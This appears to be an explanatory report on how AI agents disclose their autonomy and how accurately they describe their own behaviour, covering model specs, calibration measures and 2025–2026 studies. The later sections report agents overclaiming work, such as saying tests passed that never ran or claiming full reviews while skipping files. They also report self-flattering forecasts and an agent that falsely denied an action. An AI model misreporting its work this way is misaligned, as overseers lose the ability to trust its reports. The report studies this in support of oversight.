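Since September 2025, OpenAI has asked its models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, like a consultant with a contract. The scope covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs. But the agreement can be implicit, so this principle alone doesn't require a model to tell the user what it believes it may do. The user and the model could therefore assume different scopes and not notice until the model acts.

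OpenAI asks models to minimise the irreversible side effects of their actions and disclose them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision moved this principle from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Under the 2025 rules, a developer can override user-level principles too. If that still holds, a business could tell its agent not to report side effects to customers. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays Claude Opus's view that it makes no functional difference.

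A new section on oversight requires the model to make its actions easy to understand and to flag any sign that oversight has been compromised. The model also must not delegate an action that it is forbidden to take itself.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Telling a user "I'm on it" after the work has stopped can create such an impression.

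Anthropic lists the standards of a conscientious professional, which include doing what you say you will do, staying within what you are authorised to do, and being honest about what you did and didn't do. It asks Claude to be open with the people it works for about how it expects AIs, including itself, to behave. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself.

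The constitution has no specific rule about background work or about telling users which approvals are switched on, so Claude has to work out what to tell them from the general standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, so it doesn't determine whether an application shows that a task is still running.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the October version still includes a warning that models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025), which audited models against their makers' published specifications, also found significant gaps.

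### What a model can and cannot see

An honest model can still give a wrong answer if it lacks the facts. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely has information about safeguards outside that interaction.

| Subject | What the model can usually see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The list and descriptions it was given | Whether a login has expired or an administrator has blocked a tool |
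| Instructions | Messages from the operator and user | Earlier messages that the software has cut from a long conversation |
| Approvals | Any approval rule written in its instructions | Whether prompts are switched on, and who or what answers them |
| Review | A reviewer's comments, if someone adds them to the conversation | Whether anyone reads the output before it is used |
| Other agents | Messages they send to it | What they are doing elsewhere, and who instructed them |
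| Later work | A scheduling tool, if it has one | Whether the application will start it again |

Approvals are especially hard for an agent to see when the surrounding software handles them. In OpenAI's service for building agents, for example, the developer's application manages permission to visit websites. If an agent asks to open a page and gets it, the result may look the same whether a person read the request, approved it without reading it, or had turned the prompts off earlier. So an agent that tells its user "you approved this" may know only that the action ran.

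An AI system may be unable to tell whether anyone will review its output. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec states that a model used through the API cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer. A claims-handling agent may therefore write "a colleague will check this" when its output goes straight to the customer.

Even the conversation is an imperfect record. Developers can insert messages that appear to come from the model but that it never generated. ChatGPT can also drop the older part of a long conversation, and the user may not know which part is missing. So someone who wrote "never delete anything without asking me" in the morning may ask in the afternoon what the agent will do without permission, and get an answer that leaves out the rule.

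Operators can close many of these gaps by adding a few lines to the agent's instructions that state which actions need approval, who gives it, and whether the session continues after a reply. A tool that looks up the current settings would be better still, since users can change them halfway through a session. Without either, training the model to be more honest can only make it acknowledge that it lacks this information.

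### What a good statement contains

A good statement about autonomy covers what the agent will do without asking, what needs approval and from whom, what continues after the reply, and what the agent cannot see. An office agent might write:

"I can search the web and edit this draft without asking you. I need your approval to send an email and the finance team's approval to pay an invoice. I stop working when this reply ends. I can't see whether anyone checks the draft after I save it."

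The user learns something different from each sentence: what to watch, which requests to expect, when to come back, and whether to arrange a review. A description of abilities alone leaves the user unsure how autonomous the agent is, because "I can send emails" might mean that the agent has an email tool or that it will use the tool without asking permission.

The agent doesn't need to repeat all four sentences in every conversation. An agent asked to correct a comma can skip the statement. Before starting a long or risky task, it should give the parts that could change the user's plans, while the user can still act on them.

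The answers to one question, "Will you keep working on this tonight?", show how much depends on the software around the model.

| System | What happens after the reply | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Nothing, until the user writes again | "No. Work stops when this reply ends. I can transcribe the first page now, and you can message me for the next one." |
| Agent with a scheduled task | The software starts a new turn at 2 a.m. | "Not continuously. A run is scheduled for 2 a.m. to look for new sources and update the draft. It will stop if it needs the paid database, unless you approve that now." |
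| Agent unsure of its settings | The agent can't tell | "I don't know, because I can't see whether this app will run me again. Don't count on finished work by morning. If you want no changes overnight, pause the session." |

The chatbot can answer "no" only if its instructions or training give it good reason to think it is running in a plain chat. Offering to do one page immediately is also more useful than just answering "no", since this method eventually worked for the TechRadar editor.

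The agent with a scheduled task should check the schedule before answering, because the user may have cancelled the run since the agent set it up. It should also mention any approval the run will need. Otherwise the agent may reach the paid database at five past two and have to wait for approval until the user wakes up.

An agent that is unsure whether its work will continue should warn users against assuming either outcome. A user with a deadline should plan as if the work will stop, and one worried about unwanted changes should plan as if it will continue. Answering "probably not" would help the first user but could harm the second. The agent should say "I don't know" only after checking whatever it can, including any tool that shows the session's status.

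### Objections

An agent that says "I'll stop at midnight and wait for you" sounds like a person describing their plans, which may make it seem more independent. Researchers have not yet measured whether "I" raises perceived autonomy, but operators can easily avoid the risk by having the agent write "This session ends at midnight" instead. The Corion experiments also suggest that a plain statement of what a system does on its own weakens the effect of human-like talk. Phrases such as "I've decided to" or "I'd rather" are worth avoiding in any case, because they suggest that the agent governs itself and give the user no information about its permissions.

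Operators can also have good reasons for confidentiality. A bank that reviews transfers above a certain amount doesn't want its agent to reveal the amount, because thieves would stay below it. The agent can still tell customers that staff review some transfers and that it can't discuss which ones. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution says Claude may decline to reveal an operator's instructions but must not deceive users about them. It also says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why. OpenAI's rule about instructions that a model cannot fulfil also has caveats for privileged information.

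Confidentiality is a much weaker defence when the secret is how autonomous the system is. If contractors complete a shopping app's orders by hand, as prosecutors allege they did at Nate, an agent that tells customers "I placed your order automatically" is misinforming them. It could decline to describe how the company fulfils orders, although customers might reasonably draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

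The hardest objection to answer is that users ignore disclaimers. In the AAA Foundation's driving experiment, accurate warnings in the training materials did not prevent false beliefs. People who approve nearly every prompt may read an agent's statements no more carefully than they read the prompts.

A direct answer to a user's own question probably gets more attention than a standing notice. The TechRadar editor asked how long the work would take, and would presumably have changed plans on learning that it had stopped. Such answers don't help people who never ask, and researchers have yet to test whether such statements change what agents' users do. Where a misunderstanding could do serious harm, the software should also show whether a task is running and block actions that need approval, so that safety doesn't depend on users reading a statement. Even a clear statement doesn't help if it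 is false, and models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately.

### Disclosure by the maker

A company can describe its product's autonomy itself, and it has access to settings and code that the model can't see. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue developers "autonomy certificates" that describe an agent's behavior for other developers and agents. They expect the certificates to help with assessing risks, designing safety frameworks and building systems in which several agents work together.

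Certificates could fill one of the gaps in the table above. An agent about to share work with an unfamiliar agent could check that agent's certificate instead of trusting its description of itself. Certificates would be less useful to someone who wants to know what an agent will do tonight, because an operator can switch off approval prompts in moments, and a certificate issued for the earlier configuration would then understate the agent's autonomy. A certificate would therefore have to specify the settings it covers, and the agent would still have to report its current settings.

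The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, collects what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents, including their autonomy and the controls available to users. It relies on public information and correspondence with the companies. It found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. An index like this helps a business compare products before buying, but it can't record how the business later configures the product it chooses.

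Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. It would not have helped the TechRadar editor, who knew that ChatGPT was an AI but was wrong about whether it was still working.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, are more relevant to the problem. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, instructions covering its capabilities, its limitations and the measures for human oversight. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. These duties were also originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until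 as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. Many office and coding agents are not classed as high-risk in any case.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, signatories must provide a specification of how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it ranks conflicting instructions, and its system prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Such a specification can show whether a company wants its model to be honest about background work, but not whether a shop that built its own assistant on that model has scheduled the assistant to run overnight. Customers would have to learn that from the shop or the assistant.

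## How accurately AI systems describe their own behaviour

A user deciding how closely to watch an agent may rely on its self-reports. These include predictions of how it will behave ("I won't go beyond what you asked"), predictions of whether it will succeed ("I can fix this bug alone"), and descriptions of what it has done ("I checked every file"). Researchers have tested these reports against measured behaviour, test results and action logs, mostly in 2026 and mostly with coding agents.

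### Asking a model what it would do

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), published in September, reports the broadest test of behavioural predictions. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. The test had twelve entries: six small and mid-size models, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three run both with and without extra reasoning.

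Each evaluation measures a behaviour under many conditions. In the test of sycophancy, for example, the conditions are exam subjects. The researchers recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user disagreed, then asked the model to predict these rates.

The study scored the predictions with Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows whether predictions rise and fall with the true rates. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of law questions, 20% of physics questions and 30% of history questions. Predictions of 40%, 50% and 60% would score +1 because they follow the right pattern, even though each is 30 points too high. Predictions of 60%, 50% and 40% would score −1 because they reverse it. If a model predicts 0% for every subject, its predictions show no pattern and the study counts the correlation as zero.

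When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of +0.04 with what they did, which is practically no relationship. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to +0.24. Even a perfect predictor would score below +1 because the measured rates come from limited samples, but the models typically reached only about 27% of the highest achievable correlation.

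A positive correlation between a model's answers about itself and its behaviour doesn't prove self-knowledge. Someone can predict that they will make more mistakes on a hard exam than on an easy one just by knowing which exam is harder. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behaviour.

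| What the models were shown | Questions about the model itself | Questions about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

With the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself, since the difference between +0.28 and +0.24 is within the margin of error. Each model's answers also fit other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 versus +0.27). The most likely explanation is that models describe how AI assistants usually behave, which they could have learned from text about AI assistants.

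This result would mean little if all models behaved alike. They nearly did on the capability test, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On the two evaluations of agents breaking policies, the figure was as high as 97%, so an accurate self-description would have been noticeable. In these evaluations, a model's answers about itself did predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general (+0.11 versus −0.09, and +0.22 versus +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21), so there is little sign of self-knowledge even here. The models also saw only the opening of each interaction, which makes long interactions hard to predict.

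Larger models' direct self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, but the comparison covered four evaluations and was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement with size.

### Flattering answers

Naming the model in the question changed how high its estimates were. On the six evaluations where a high rate means more harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the test gave estimates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact test questions, the gap was 9 points. On the capability test, where a high score is good, they gave themselves higher scores than agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

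The models' direct self-reports also understated their harmful behaviour, by 19 points on average and by 42 points on PropensityBench, which tests whether agents misuse tools under pressure. Someone who asks an agent "Would you ever go beyond what I asked?" is therefore likely to get an answer that understates how much it does without permission.

How accurately models describe their own behaviour depends partly on how the question is asked. They often denied any harmful behaviour when asked directly how often they engaged in it, but gave more informative answers when asked which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely. Answers to these forced-choice questions correlated +0.22 with the models' actual behaviour, compared with +0.04 for the direct questions.

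Models also misdescribe their ordinary working habits. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire about 23 habits with how the same models carried out 86 everyday tasks for a simulated user. The questions were about typical rather than ideal behaviour, and each model answered each one ten times. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% expected from random answers.

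| Habit | Share of questionnaire answers | Share of observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly admits a mistake when the user points out a problem | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Qualifies its conclusion | 100% | 31.3% |
| Explains that requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 67.9% | 27.4% |
| Shows no check of its first result | 75.7% | 59.6% |

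The gap of more than 70 points for admitting mistakes overstates the error, because the questionnaire asks what a model typically does. A model that admits mistakes in 40% of cases, and does nothing else as often, should choose "explicit admission" every time. Even so, the answer was wrong for nearly all of the 14 models. All of them chose explicit admission most often in the questionnaire (one of them in a tie), but it was the most common behaviour of only one.

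The models also overstated the unflattering habits in the last two rows of the table. Song and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that models always choose the most desirable answer. Blandfort and Pawar have better evidence of self-flattery because they changed only whom the question was about.

Song and colleagues also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of the other 13 models. The average match was 48.7%, compared with 50.9% for the model's own behaviour, so these self-descriptions were nearly as generic as those in the other study. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with answers that had a 56.5% match with its own behaviour and a 31.8% match with the other models' behaviour. This could reflect self-knowledge, or Opus 5 may behave more like the careful assistant that models tend to describe. The second explanation would be more likely if other models' answers fit Opus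 5's behaviour equally well.

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), points in the same direction. It found that 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because a score on a rating scale and a share of choices are different quantities, and because the models in the choice scenarios were advising a friend, not acting for themselves.

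### Training a model to describe itself

A developer could measure a model's behaviour and train the model to report the results. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, but the training also changed the behaviour, which they call a fixed-point problem.

Suppose a model gives in to a user's objections 30% of the time, and its developer trains it to answer "30%" when asked how often it does so. The same network produces both the answer and the behaviour, so the training may also lower the actual rate to 20%, which makes the new answer wrong. The developer could measure again and train the model to say "20%", but this might change its behaviour once more. The process succeeds only if the model's answer still matches its behaviour after a round of training.

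In this experiment, training a model on its overall rates improved its reports of such rates, but not its predictions when given the exact test questions.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had more success in August with narrower questions. Their benchmark has nine types of question, such as whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer, or how often its code would contain a certain feature. Models got credit only for doing better than a simple rule that ignores the particular example, because otherwise a model that rarely changes its answers could score well by always predicting "no change".

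Current models beat that rule but still made basic mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading fact to a simple arithmetic problem would not change their answer. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would call at least one of the built-in functions on a list, but it did so in only one of five samples.

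Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward open models from three families for accurately predicting their own behaviour. Overall scores improved in all three families. They compared the predictions with behaviour measured after training, so the gains did not come just from describing the earlier versions accurately. Updating the training answers as the models changed made no significant difference. Changes in behaviour during training are therefore a smaller problem when they are slight and the questions concern single prompts. It is still unclear whether the problem can be overcome for broad questions about how an agent will behave.

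Better predictions didn't necessarily come from better self-knowledge. A trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, although another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. An accurate answer is useful to a user whatever its source, but the user has less reason to ask the agent itself if another model can supply it.

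Giving a model a record of its past behaviour is an alternative to training. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, this raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.19, but a separate model that read the same record reached +0.28. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models accurately repeat performance figures they are given but struggle to judge their abilities reliably from experience. An agent that looks up its record could therefore give better answers than one that relies on what it learned in training.

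### Predicting whether the work will succeed

When an agent predicts that it can finish a job, it makes a claim about how much autonomy it can handle reliably. Users may stop checking its work if they believe this claim. In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested such predictions on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes across several files (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*).

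The researchers had an agent attempt each task, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely the work was to be correct. They also asked for a prediction before the attempt. In another version, they told the reviewing agent its job was to find problems and asked it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted on reviewing the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
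|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A user who believed GPT's reviews would expect 27 failures in 100 tasks and get 65. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so their job was harder than many real reviews, where an agent can run the project's tests before answering.

Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. In one task, the change was a one-line addition that looked plausible but failed. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, after following the code further and finding that another function would still leave the new field out of the result.

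Lower estimates are closer to the truth when most attempts fail, but they don't necessarily help the user decide which work to check. GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so subtracting a constant could have produced the same improvement. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell more on failures than on successes (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), which suggests that the search for bugs gave them useful information. But the sample had so few successes that chance could account for those differences.

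A reviewer's average estimate can match the success rate even if the reviewer can't tell successes from failures. If it gives every task a 35% chance and 35% of tasks succeed, its average is exactly right, but the user learns nothing about any particular task. In the ordinary reviews, GPT ranked a success above a failure only about 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, when guessing would give 50%. Predictions made before the attempt were slightly better for all three models, perhaps because finished code looks convincing, but these differences were too small to be certain.

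The researchers also asked for predictions during the work, when a warning would be most useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through, but the drop was larger on tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many attempts that would have succeeded.

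Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested, though most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. When failure was costly, the models made roughly sensible decisions given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they took on tasks they should have declined. Only some became less overconfident after seeing their own failures.

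### Newer models and trained forecasts

Later models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and the newer results are less uniform. *AgentTime* (October 2026) had agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and both often predicted a score near 80% when the actual score was lower.

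Their successors erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its score, and on several runs its estimate was in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. Subtracting 20 points from every agent's estimate would therefore make the older models' estimates more accurate but Opus 5's less accurate. Opus 5 was still far too optimistic at times. On one task involving the source code of the programming language PHP, both newer models recognised that the work had gone badly but estimated their scores at around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

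These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kaddour and colleagues, because an estimated score of 80% describes how good the work is, while an 80% chance of success describes how likely it is to pass. An agent could estimate one accurately but not the other.

Overconfidence also appears outside programming. *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) tested eight models on embodied tasks, in which an agent has to act on its surroundings. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, and for all eight models the final assessments were more accurate than the initial ones, though still usually too high. Asking such an agent again at the end is therefore useful, but it doesn't replace checking the work.

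Developers can train agents to predict their own success more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small open model state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it when that confidence matched the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

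The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell whether a particular attempt was going well. Its predictions could therefore help a user decide what to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding when to step in. The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents, so the improvement may not be the same size in those agents.

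### What summaries leave out

After a long session, most users read the agent's closing summary rather than its action log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. Over four-fifths of the sessions used Claude Code. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

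A short summary has to leave out most actions, many of them routine, such as opening a file. When the researchers gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log. This figure shows how little a reader can reconstruct from a summary, but not whether the omitted actions mattered. The researchers also identified 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, but did not report how many of these the summaries mentioned. That number would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on summaries.

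Summaries were only slightly less complete when something went wrong. They omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. Because summaries of good sessions also leave out a lot, an incomplete summary is not a warning sign.

The study also examined whether summaries follow the agent's plan or its actions. The researchers converted the plan, the log and the summary into sequences of actions, using six categories such as reading, writing and running commands. They calculated how much of the summary's sequence appeared in the plan and how much appeared in the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never run the tests. The summary "I read the file, edited it and tested it" would then match the plan better than the log.

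Overall, summaries did not resemble the plan more than they resembled the log. But the further the work departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55). If this reflects how agents write summaries, a user is most likely to read about the planned work in sessions where the agent did something else.

Some of that correlation may come from the way the researchers measured it. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the summary poorly, so the two measures can be correlated even if the plan did not influence the summary. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and summary, which barely changed the result, but they did not adjust for the variety of actions in the log. The sequences also record only the kind of each action, so a summary can name the wrong file and still match the log perfectly.

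### Claims of work that agents skipped

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count claims that the log did not support, which is a different problem from leaving actions out. They used simple rules to match some claims to the log, for example by file name, and had a language model judge the rest. The model found no support for 35.3% of all claims.

The researchers then checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the agents' claims, but the human reader accepted only 36. They disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those the model had accepted a claim that the human did not. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. The researchers therefore concluded only that the true rate of false claims is probably higher than 35.3%, since the model was too lenient.

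The hand check found clear examples of inaccurate summaries. One summary stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push command.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests why a model might be a lenient judge. In one set of tasks, judges treated an agent's confident language as evidence that it had finished, and in another they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. The study avoided this problem by checking the final state of the software. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly state when they have finished reported success in 75.8% of their failures. In a separate benchmark, the rate of such false reports was 3% where an independent process could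 verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% elsewhere.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested recent models for false claims in September. They asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Software then checked whether at least one line unique to each file had reached the agent. This standard is generous, since an agent could get credit for a long file after seeing only one line. The files were few enough to fit into every model's working memory.

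In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the agent's report with the list of missed files. This is easier than matching imprecise claims to a long log, but it still relies on a model's reading of the report. They called an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of these: claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Disclosed the gap |
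|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made false claims, but three-quarters of its incomplete reviews would have misled users because they did not mention the missing files. A test that counted only false statements would have rated it the most honest model in the table.

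Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the material, while agents that had seen every file missed 32.4%. Requiring agents to share the work with other agents made complete reviews more common, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

The finding that 80% of incomplete reviews misled users comes from five demanding scenarios, which the researchers designed partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so it isn't a rate for agents' work in general. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. For ordinary use, they cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. Because this is a share of those episodes rather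 than of all sessions, it doesn't show how often a user should expect a false report.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training contributes to misleading reports. If developers reward a convincing report without checking the work behind it, a model can learn to write convincing reports whether or not it did the work. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The new experiment did not test the cause, and OpenAI's training may have helped more with tasks an agent cannot finish than with tasks it could finish but doesn't.

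In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

### Statements about autonomy itself

Few studies have tested the statements that matter most for judging an agent's autonomy, such as which actions it will take without asking, whether it will keep working after it replies, and who approved its actions. The closest result comes from Song and colleagues' questionnaire. There, 91.4% of answers described the model as usually asking its user questions both before and after delivering its work, but it did so in only 15.9% of observed cases. A user who believed those answers would expect to be consulted more often than they are. But most such questions concern preferences or missing details, so an agent that asks which font to use may still delete a folder without permission.

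The existing results probably apply better to some statements about autonomy than to others. "I need your approval to send an email" describes a setting. If the operator has written the rule into the agent's instructions, the agent only has to repeat it, which models do fairly well. "If you refuse, I won't look for another way to send it" predicts behaviour, and the evidence gives a user little reason to rely on that prediction. "You approved this email" describes a past event, which the user can check against the action log if the software records who answered the prompt.

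## How to test whether statements about autonomy are calibrated

An agent's forecasts, reports of past actions and descriptions of its settings each need different evidence. In the strict sense, calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it applies only to forecasts. A statement about a setting is already true or false when the agent makes it.

### What can settle each kind of statement

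| Statement about | Example | Evidence that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Present permissions | "I need your approval to send an email" | The settings in force when the agent said it |
| Future behaviour | "I'm 95% likely to ask before an irreversible action" | How often it asked, over many logged cases |
| Success | "There's an 80% chance that this fix works" | The outcomes of many tasks with such forecasts |
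| Past actions | "You approved the email to the client" | The action log, ideally with a second record from another system |

Testers go wrong when they use evidence for one kind of statement to judge another kind. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. For example, a setting that requires approval for emails doesn't prove that somebody approved an email the agent sent last Tuesday.

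Zhao and colleagues ask testers to specify four things before looking at any records: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records they need and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In their invented example, a firm says "a person approves every external email". The tester narrows this to emails with attachments that the agent sent in March. A signed-in person must have approved each email's recipient and attachment before it was sent, through a server the agent doesn't control.

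A tester can judge a claim about autonomy to be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". For example, the claim might be that a person approved every email an agent sent in March. If one email has a confirmation in the agent's own chat window but no matching approval in the server's complete log, that email alone contradicts the claim. If the server's log for another email is lost, that case is undecidable. To support the claim, the tester must match every email with an approval. Even then, the tester could not tell from the records whether the person who approved an email had understood it.

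### Scoring forecasts

A single exception doesn't refute "I'm 95% likely to ask before an irreversible action", so the tester has to count how often the agent asks. Suppose the log contains 40 cases in which the agent was about to take such an action, and it asked first in 30 of them. Let *p* be the forecast for a case, *y* be 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, and *N* be the number of cases.

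The signed bias is the average difference between forecast and outcome:

bias = sum of (p − y) ÷ N

Here the difference is 0.95 − 0.75 = +0.20. The agent overstates how often it asks by 20 percentage points, so a user who believes this claim will underestimate the agent's autonomy.

The Brier score squares each difference before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out:

Brier score = sum of (p − y)² ÷ N

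A perfect forecaster scores 0. The agent's squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 in each of the 30 cases where it asked and 0.95² = 0.9025 in each of the other 10. The average is (30 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025) ÷ 40, or about 0.228. A forecaster who said 75% every time would score about 0.188.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and results after the tester has grouped similar forecasts together. If a group contains *n* cases, then

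expected calibration error = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Discrimination measures whether forecasts are higher when the event happens than when it doesn't. The tester pairs each case in which the agent asked with each case in which it didn't, and calculates the share of pairs in which the first case had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

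The table compares the agent with three invented forecasters on the same 40 cases.

| Forecasts | Bias | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% every time (the agent) | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 75% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 30 cases (it asked in 27), 30% for ten (it asked in 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| 100% for 30 cases (it asked in 20), 0% for ten (it asked in all 10) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.33 |

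The last three forecasters all have zero bias, but only the one that separates 90% cases from 30% cases helps a user decide when to watch. The one that always predicts 75% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one deletion from another. The last forecaster is harmful because the user would relax in the cases that need watching.

Testers therefore need more than one measure. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for studies of users, recommends reporting accuracy and calibration beside it. Calibration can improve without any improvement in discrimination, as Kaddour and colleagues' tests of coding agents show. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work, its expected calibration error was 0.42. Statistically rescaling its forecasts cut the error to 0.01 but kept them in the same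 order, so the model was still little better than chance at telling good work from bad.

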